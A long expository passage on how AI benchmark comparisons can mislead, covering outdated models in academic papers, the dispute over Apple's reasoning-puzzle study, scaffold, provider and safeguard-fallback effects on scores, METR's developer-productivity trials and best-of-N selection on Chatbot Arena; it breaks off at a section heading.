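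The choice of tests can also favour one kind of model. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. They acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skills instead of one number, partly because a single scale of difficulty can't represent the fact that some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

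Finally, the index inherits some of the selective reporting it is supposed to correct. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherrypick the scores they publish, and its own runs reduce the resulting bias but don't remove it. If four of a model's ten scores come from its developer and each is 5 points too high, the plain average is still 2 points too high. Leaving out a bad result has a similar effect, because the calculation can use only the scores it has. Epoch AI took developers' reports largely to add older benchmarks, so this bias may well fall more heavily on older models, which would make progress since those models look slower than it was.

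## The view that published tests miss what current models can do

Some critics worry less about inflated capability gaps than about abilities that published tests miss. They argue that a model that solves a problem it hasn't seen before clearly has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or a code interpreter, or a newer model might have succeeded. Careless testing therefore tends to make AI look weaker than it is, and the error can grow as models gain tools and settings that researchers leave switched off.

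Published tests can hide a capability gap between old and new models in two ways. Researchers may test an old model and write up the result as a finding about "AI", so that readers assume current models are no better. Or they may restrict the test so tightly that old and new models both fail. Suppose an old model and a new one would score 20% and 70% if they could run code, but 1% and 2% if they couldn't. A test that didn't let them run code would shrink the gap from 50 points to 1.

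### How far behind the tested models are

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how outdated the models tested in academic papers are. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT" in the title, and found 112,303 records. An AI model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, screened these and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task, such as medical diagnosis or legal work, and gave a numerical result.

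The study compared the best model tested in each paper with the frontier, meaning the best model publicly available at the time of the test, and measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the 12,668 papers where this was possible, the median gap was 10.45 points. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model itself, while in a quarter of them the best model tested was at least 16.7 points behind.

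Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the size of the median paper's gap, 10.45 points, by comparing two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 on the index, and Claude Opus 4.5, which is one major version newer and belongs to a more powerful product line, scores 149.9. The median paper's gap is about 1.3 times this 7.9-point difference. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress.

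The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). Researchers moved to better models, but only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier advanced. GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

### Old models, lesser models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts, which they measure separately.

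- **Age.** The tested model is older than the frontier model of the day.
- **Tier.** The researchers tested a lesser version when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.
- **Undisclosed settings.** Readers can't tell how the researchers ran the model, for example whether it could use tools or had its reasoning mode switched on.

The tier result is the least reliable. Among 4,014 papers where a stronger sibling was available, the sibling led the tested model by a median of 12.63 points. But 2,588 of those papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and they count only because the study's release dates for the two models are exactly 90 days apart, the longest interval its rules allow. Using OpenAI's release date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, excludes these papers and lowers the median to 8.54. On Artificial Analysis's index, the median is zero.

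The evidence on settings is much stronger. Of 1,044 abstracts on models that can reason at length before answering, 2.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. Full texts are a fairer test because abstracts are short, but only 21.2% of 524 full texts disclosed it. Of 3,052 full texts, 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied.

Small handicaps can compound. If nine settings each reduced a model's performance by 10%, and the effects were independent, the model would keep 39% of its original performance. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a chain of nine downgrades that lowers Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. The example shows how handicaps can compound, but it is poor evidence of how large the combined effect is, because six of the steps are estimates and the three measured ones also switch to an older model.

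These omissions matter more when a paper's conclusion is about AI in general. After correcting for labelling errors, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor give the hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini with no tools, web search or reasoning mode and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper might report this as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor or regulator reading it would have no reason to suspect that the study tested only one small model.

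Some of these conclusions are justified. One success shows that some AI system can do a task, but one model's failure is weak evidence about the others. A researcher who tests every leading model has far better grounds for a general conclusion than one who tests a single cheap model, but both count equally toward the 52.5% figure.

### How reliable the 10-point figure is

Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. When a paper said "ChatGPT" without giving a version, their main analysis treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least flattering reading. The result depends heavily on both assumptions.

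| Assumption | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| Papers that mention an unversioned "ChatGPT" left out | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |

The 3.52-point figure involves no guesses about dates because it comes from the 746 papers that stated one. Those papers aren't typical, since about 28% of medical papers stated a date, compared with 5% of coding papers. The figure is close to the one for tests a year before publication, so 180 days may be too short.

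For someone reading a new paper, the date of the test matters less than how far the tested model trails the frontier on the day the paper appears. The 14.84 in the table is a fair estimate of that lag. Uncertainty about the test date mainly makes it harder to tell how much of the lag the researchers could have avoided by choosing a better model, and how much built up while they wrote the paper and waited for publication.

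The 2.21-point figure is probably too low. Gringras and Salahshoor had assumed that "ChatGPT" meant GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found 189 papers whose full text named the model. The assumption was right in 70 of them and overstated the gap in the other 119, which had used a better model. But in 46 of 75 tests from after GPT-4o's release, researchers had used an older model than GPT-4o.

A paper with a large gap may still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any experiments, and a current model might fail at the same task. The size of the gap matters, but the finding that it is reliably above zero means little, because a paper can hardly test a model better than the best one available.

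They had preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them and the planned analysis in advance, and one failed. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones. The negative papers' models were actually 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% interval from 0.79 closer to 0.20 further away). The study therefore gives no general support to the suspicion that sceptics pick weak models to make AI look bad, since enthusiasts' models were about equally out of date.

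This result weakens one argument for the view that tests miss what models can do. If old models were the main reason for negative findings, one might expect those findings to cluster in the papers whose models were furthest behind the frontier. But positive and negative papers often study different tasks, so the comparison can't show whether a particular failure would disappear with a newer model. The average may also combine opposite patterns, since negative papers tested models 0.90 points further behind the frontier than positive ones among journal papers, but 1.72 points closer to it among preprints. These differences are only suggestive because they come from two of 14 such analyses, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

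### Apple's claim of a limit on reasoning

The best-known dispute over whether a test had found a real limit began in June 2025, when six researchers at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers suspected that leaked questions had inflated scores on mathematics benchmarks, so they tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust.

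Two of the puzzles caused most of the argument. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

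The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had no tools. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write less, though it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models a correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental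 barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Unsolvable puzzles and long answers

Lawsen (2025) replied to Apple's paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection was that Apple's team had scored models as failing some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. The team had used a three-person boat for the larger groups, and with that boat the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs.

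Lawsen also objected that the Tower of Hanoi test measured whether models could write very long answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. Some outputs had ended early with a note that the answer was being kept short. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, nearly all the answers were right. The trial was too small for firm statistics.

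The argument about length has a serious weakness, which Lawsen acknowledged. Most models collapsed before nine disks, but by the corrected estimate they wouldn't have run out of tokens until 12 or 13. An early draft had put that limit at about seven, close to where the models collapsed, because it wrongly assumed that they must repeat the whole list of moves at each step.

A low, constant error rate is a simpler explanation for much of the Tower of Hanoi result. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which is what one would expect from a model that makes a mistake about once every 150 moves. At that rate, the share of puzzles solved would fall very steeply as disks are added.

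| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake at one slip per 150 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

R1 collapsed at nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A sudden drop to zero doesn't require a sudden loss of ability, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of chances to go wrong. However, a steady error rate can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

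Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained the second change by saying that larger groups need a boat for four, which alters the structure of the puzzle. They kept their conclusions, and several of their replies have force:

- The models' first mistakes came far too early for the token limit to be the cause. With eight disks, which takes 255 moves, they typically went wrong around move 40 or 50.
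- Most models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves.
- R1 still collapsed when the team removed the randomness from its answers.

They also defended the ban on tools. Programs that solve these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a model could produce one from memory. They compared this to a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out. This is a fair reason to test models without tools, but it limits the conclusion to what models can do without them.

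### What later experiments found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing, and the model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, a puzzle that is easier than its size suggests. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It had little trouble with two-person boats, which Apple's team had used for the three-pair puzzle that most of their models failed. That failure therefore seems specific to particular models rather than general to reasoning models.

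On Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, output length did not fully explain the failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, but Gemini's success rate still fell sharply at about eight disks. Results were worse when two copies of the model worked together, as they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

A better system around the model can overcome this weakness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, into single steps. For each step, it collected several answers, threw out any that looked unreliable, and accepted one once it led the vote by a large enough margin. The system made no mistakes, though a model working alone would almost certainly have failed.

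Newer models still have a similar weakness. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), Koplow, Galanti and Poggio asked models to uncover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. They supplied the correct earlier terms so that mistakes couldn't carry over, but each new term required more calculation than the last. Without tools, both small and frontier models' success rate at finding the next term collapsed as the formula grew, but it did not collapse when they could write and run code.

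Shojaee and colleagues were right that models are bad at carrying out long calculations unaided, but they had much weaker grounds for suggesting a fundamental barrier to reasoning in general. Koplow and colleagues themselves cite reported solutions to previously unsolved problems as a sign that models can reason to some extent about unfamiliar ones.

Their experiment also shows how a hard test can hide a capability gap. Without tools, the smaller models collapsed after fewer terms than the frontier models. A test of medium length would therefore show the frontier models' lead, but a much longer one could hide it because the frontier models would collapse too.

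## Were the models tested under the same conditions?

If an evaluator had let only one of two equally able models run code in Koplow and colleagues' experiment, they would have measured a large gap between the models. Besides tools, evaluators need to match the scaffold, prompt, reasoning setting, test-time budget, number of attempts, hosting provider, execution environment (the machine the model works on) and checkpoint. Some of these barely change a score, but others change it by more than the gaps that developers announce.

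### What happens when only the settings change

Epoch AI measured several of these effects by testing the same model under different conditions. Scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond varied by 6 points between settings, which probably meant little, since repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Prompts and settings used to matter more. Anthropic reported 65% on the same test for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings that developers often don't publish.

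The scaffold matters far more when the model has to act, as GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking did on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that both models scored between about 55% and 72% in Epoch AI's chart of results from three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved Kimi's score by up to 15 points, nearly as much as the roughly 17-point range across both models.

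Scores varied most with the choice of hosting provider. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaged four runs for each, and retried errors up to three times before counting them as wrong answers. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, scored around 80% at the best of 15 providers and below 40% at the worst, according to The Decoder's reading of the chart. The causes included rate limits, empty answers and length limits lower than advertised. Amazon's service didn't receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss, so the model scored the same at all three reasoning levels.

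A careful evaluator wouldn't publish the worst of these scores. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before reporting a result, but left them in here to show how much providers differ. Still, providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so tests from the first days after an open model's release may understate its lead over older models.

The execution environment can favour one model even when both get the same machine. In the Terminal-Bench experiment described earlier, Anthropic found that raising the limits to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and changed the score by no more than the noise. Above that, the extra resources helped the model solve tasks it would otherwise have failed. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of software packages, which uses up the memory if the limit is tight. Others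 write the mathematics from scratch and need much less. A tight limit will therefore favour the models that need less memory, and a looser one will help the others catch up. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched the setup. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0.

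A mismatch in the number of attempts or the budget can reverse a result. In the system card for its June 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) reported scores on ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form. Between one and five working sessions, Mythos's score rose from 84% to 93%, and the older Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 79% to 88%. With equal sessions, Mythos leads by about 5 points. Giving Mythos five sessions and Opus one would widen the gap to 14 points, and the opposite mismatch would put Opus 4 points ahead. Anthropic matched the sessions, but it had tested a near-final snapshot of Opus 4.8 rather than the version customers use.

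### A controlled test of scaffolds

Starace, an independent researcher, set out to isolate the scaffold. He tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model tried 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times each, in each of three scaffolds:

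- In ReAct, a single agent alternates between thinking and acting.
- In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plays three roles. It plans, then acts with tools, then judges the answer and can send it back for more work.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools and carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Opus scored 55.8% on Level 2 with the ReAct scaffold and 83.7% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a difference of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. Starace had predicted in a preregistered plan that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models. The Claude results fit this prediction on Level 1, where the difference between scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on Level 2, where the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points.

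All these Claude figures depend on how one treats runs interrupted by a software defect. During the experiment, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that Anthropic's own library couldn't read. Starace patched the library, but 314 runs still stopped early, all on Claude models and none in ReAct. The table shows how the treatment of these runs changes the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus on Level 2. A minus sign means Opus led.

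| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Opus, broken runs as failures | Opus, broken runs left out | GPT-5.5's lead, as failures | GPT-5.5's lead, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 76.4% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Planner-Actor-Rater | 77.9% | 69.8% | 83.7% | 8.1 | −5.8 |
| Planner-then-executor | 82.2% | 65.5% | 82.4% | 16.7 | −0.2 |

With the broken runs excluded, an evaluator who used ReAct would find GPT-5.5 far ahead, while one who used Planner-Actor-Rater would find Opus slightly ahead. An evaluator who used a different scaffold for each model could report anything from a 26-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 7-point lead for Opus.

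Counting the broken runs as failures penalizes Opus for a software fault, but excluding them may inflate its scores. The fault occurred after the software had trimmed earlier steps from a run's history, and runs long enough to need trimming were probably on harder questions. Opus's true scores in the two structured scaffolds probably lie between the two columns, so it is unclear whether Opus ever led.

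The 28-point swing in Opus's score also mixes the effect of the scaffold's structure with the effect of its tools. Starace had planned to give every scaffold the same tools, but ReAct kept its default set, which had a full web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared a tool set, and Opus's scores with them differed by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

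Haiku's results are better evidence. On Level 2, its score differed by 26 points between those two scaffolds (95% interval 17 to 36), even though the tools were identical. On Level 1, Opus led Haiku by 32 points in Planner-Actor-Rater and by 60 in planner-then-executor. Counting broken runs as failures changes those leads to 30 and 48 points. Opus is clearly the more capable model in these results, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the scaffold.

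Starace also departed from the plan by switching reasoning modes off, mainly because their cost was unpredictable. Scaffolds that force a model to plan may matter less when it already reasons at length, so the swings might be smaller under normal settings. He cut off very long inputs in some reruns. Another 34 runs failed for other reasons, such as content filters and files that were too long. In total, 5,907 of the planned 6,255 runs finished, and every unfinished run was on a Claude model. He did not make the planned submission to GAIA's hidden test set, and some models may have seen the public answers. He disclosed all of this and published the results for every combination, so readers can work out the alternatives above.

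### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Developers rarely publish such a grid, and outsiders often don't learn that conditions differed until a second test gives a different score. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as The Decoder reported. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*. The model scored about 10%. If the earlier models stayed at 2%, o3's lead shrank from about 23 points to about 8.

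The two tests differed in at least three ways. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the announcement that the score came from "aggressive" test-time settings. Such settings can greatly affect scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the December version scored 75.7% on a puzzle benchmark under a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

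The model had changed too. BusinessGhana quotes the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing than the one the foundation had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use. Epoch AI also noted that the benchmark had grown from 180 to 290 problems between the two versions it compared.

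The published figures don't show how much each change contributed to the 15-point drop. Nor do they suggest that OpenAI invented its score, since it had disclosed the unusual budget. But the December figure described a system that customers couldn't buy, and a reader who took it for the score of the coming product would have greatly overestimated o3's practical lead. (Claude Mythos Preview also had an early version and a released one, so its scores need the same check.)

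### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Part of Claude Fable 5's score could come from another model. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but restricted Mythos to selected organisations and released Fable to the public with extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. When they flag a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

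Anthropic says this switch happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Benchmarks contain more science and security questions than ordinary use does, and Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded the switch on about 8% of the tasks in its index. In Anthropic's own test on Terminal-Bench 2.1, it happened in 20.9% of attempts. Mythos, without the extra safeguards, scored 88.0% on that benchmark. Fable, with them, scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The new model's lead over Opus 4.8 was therefore 5.3 points without the extra safeguards and 1.6 points with them.

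Outside testers couldn't use Mythos, so they had to decide how to score Fable. Most of them used the programming interface, where a flagged request produced a refusal unless the tester had switched on the fallback to Opus. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond with the fallback, which put it in second place. With refusals counted as failures, Fable scored 55.56% and came 94th. On the company's overall index, which contains few such questions, the choice of scoring method changed the score by only 0.22 points.

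The 55.56% score fairly describes what a customer without the fallback would get, but it is a poor measure of how much science the model knows, since Mythos scored 94.1% on the same questions in Anthropic's test. The blended score is much closer to that, but it can't show how much Opus contributed.

Agents' Last Exam tries to separate Fable's performance from Opus's by comparing models on only the tasks that Fable completed without Opus stepping in. Fable passed 22.8% of those tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Across all tasks, Fable passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The restricted comparison better isolates Fable's performance, but it leaves out many of the science tasks, so it measures a narrower ability.

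Fable 5's successor had the same problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks on SRE Bench, and that counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. The fallback had also improved, because Vals AI now used Claude Opus 5 as well as Opus 4.8. Scores that include the fallback's help could therefore differ between Fable 5 and 5.1 even on tasks where the main model had not improved.

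Mythos's scores are the right evidence for a claim about what the underlying model can do, but only Anthropic and its partners could check them. The blended score is better for a claim about what the public can use, as long as the evaluator publishes the share of tasks that went to the other model.

### The same scaffold or each model's best?

In Starace's ReAct runs, Opus and GPT-5.5 used the same prompt and tools, but that setup suited GPT-5.5 much better. Some evaluators therefore prefer to run each model in the best scaffold available for it.

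If both models run in a common scaffold, the gap between them can't be due to one having better scaffold software, and others can easily repeat the test. The argument for using each model's best scaffold is that developers increasingly design models and products together, and users buy the combination. Testing GPT-5 outside Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could understate what it can do for customers.

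But the best scaffold is hard to identify, and it may not be the developer's own. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.0% in Anthropic's product Claude Code, 74.7% in a scaffold called Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in another called ForgeCode. The 24-point difference partly reflects how well the scaffolds are engineered, and some of it may come from tuning them to the benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied another leaderboard and concluded that in some cases asking which scaffold someone is running makes nearly as much sense as asking which model.

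*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the recent progress in practical ability came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR, a research organisation that estimates the time horizons described earlier, missed it by running every model in its own software. But METR (2026) had tested both products. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. It then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamplings of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which hints that Codex was slightly worse.

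METR's explanation is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, while the agent in its tests works alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. This answers the critic's objection for two models on METR's tasks, but not for interactive use of the products.

METR doesn't use one scaffold for every model either. It paired Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and preliminary results suggested that each model did better that way. It also gave Opus a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. When METR raised the budget for Opus in Claude Code to 32 million, the estimate barely changed, so the smaller budget probably hadn't limited Opus. Choosing between a few general scaffolds for each model is a sensible compromise if every model gets the same search. But Starace notes that METR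 once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less tuning for the others.

One table can mix both approaches. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic ran its own models in a general scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, because the previous scaffold had 2.7 times as many timeouts at one reasoning setting. It had no mini-SWE-agent score for Gemini 3.1 Pro and used the model's highest result from the public leaderboard. For GPT-5.5 it gave three figures: 81% from the leaderboard's maintainers in mini-SWE-agent, 83% from its own run of the same configuration, and 83.4% in Codex. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, which is 1.7 points above the first figure and 0.7 below the last. Giving all three figures was good practice because it lets readers see that the test couldn't show which of the two models was better.

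### When the people change as well

When an experiment measures how much a tool helps people, the evaluator also has to match the people and their tasks. METR's first trial of this kind ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer), which surprised many people who expected a speedup.

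In August 2025, METR began a second trial to test whether newer tools did better. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Someone comparing the first trial's result with the returning group's could claim an improvement of 37 percentage points in under a year.

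METR considers the new data too unreliable for that. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

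Withholding tasks from a trial can hide progress. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to about 17%.

METR therefore thinks the real speedup in early 2026 was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions that its author deliberately chose to favour a high estimate.

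The trial is hard to replace. METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method, in which an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across seven people, but nobody measured how long the tasks took without AI. METR is also considering a trial with fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would make developers less selective about the tasks they submit, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part.

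## Were the reported results a fair sample of what was run?

The developers in METR's second trial distorted its result by choosing which tasks to hand in. People who publish model comparisons also choose which versions, settings, tasks and benchmarks to show. If they choose based on the scores, the comparison can show a gap between two equally good models even when every published number is true.

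### The best of N equal models

Suppose a developer has N equally good versions of a model, tests each one once and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true value plus independent noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The highest score falls below a given level only if all N scores do. If a single score has probability Φ of falling below that level, the highest has probability Φᴺ of doing so.

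With 10 versions, the highest score has an even chance of passing the level that 93.3% of single scores fall below, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. That level is 1.50σ above the true value. The average is a little higher, because the top score is occasionally very high:

> expected excess of the best of N = σ × ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. The integral is 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.0 for N = 27.

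What that means in points depends on the leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from head-to-head results:

> chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) / 400))

A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the noise in a score at about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. The table multiplies these noise values by the exact values of the integral.

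| Versions tried | Excess in σ | Equal versions, 3,000 votes | Equal versions, 1,000 votes | Unequal versions, 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 6 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 | 32 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 | 42 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 | 47 |

The last column uses an example from Singh and colleagues in which the versions' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The excess is much larger, but only about 9% of it is due to luck. The rest arises because the top scorer usually is one of the better versions.

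### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues wanted to know who was picking winners in this way. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its own model appeared in too few votes. They combined records of about 2 million votes with the leaderboard's history for 243 models, but the published records left out private tests. So between January and March 2025 they also collected 5,864 match-ups from the site by script, asking each model who it was and who had trained it. (The site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity.)

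"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. It found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate, because models can be wrong about who made them and 14 could not be identified. The counts cover three months that included Meta's preparations for a launch, so other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times.

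The developer saw every version's score, but the public saw only the score of the version that the developer released. To estimate the benefit of testing several versions, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1,200. Trying 20 of them raised the expected best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 versions.) By the calculation above, a 50-point rise implies that the measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. The size of the rise depends almost entirely on that standard deviation.

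They then tried it on the real site, entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the 17-point difference is ordinary luck, as the test was meant to show. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Luck alone is less likely to explain that 38-point gap.

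Singh and colleagues argue that the same companies also gained in other ways:

- **Data.** Private versions bring in users' prompts, which a developer can train on. Running three versions instead of one raised the share of prompts that Cohere collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. When the team increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training from none to 70%, its win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU did not improve.
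- **Exposure.** On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in about 34% of the sampled match-ups, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.
- **Removal.** By the team's count, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, while users' prompts were changing, reordered the whole ranking.

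### The operators' reply and the new rules

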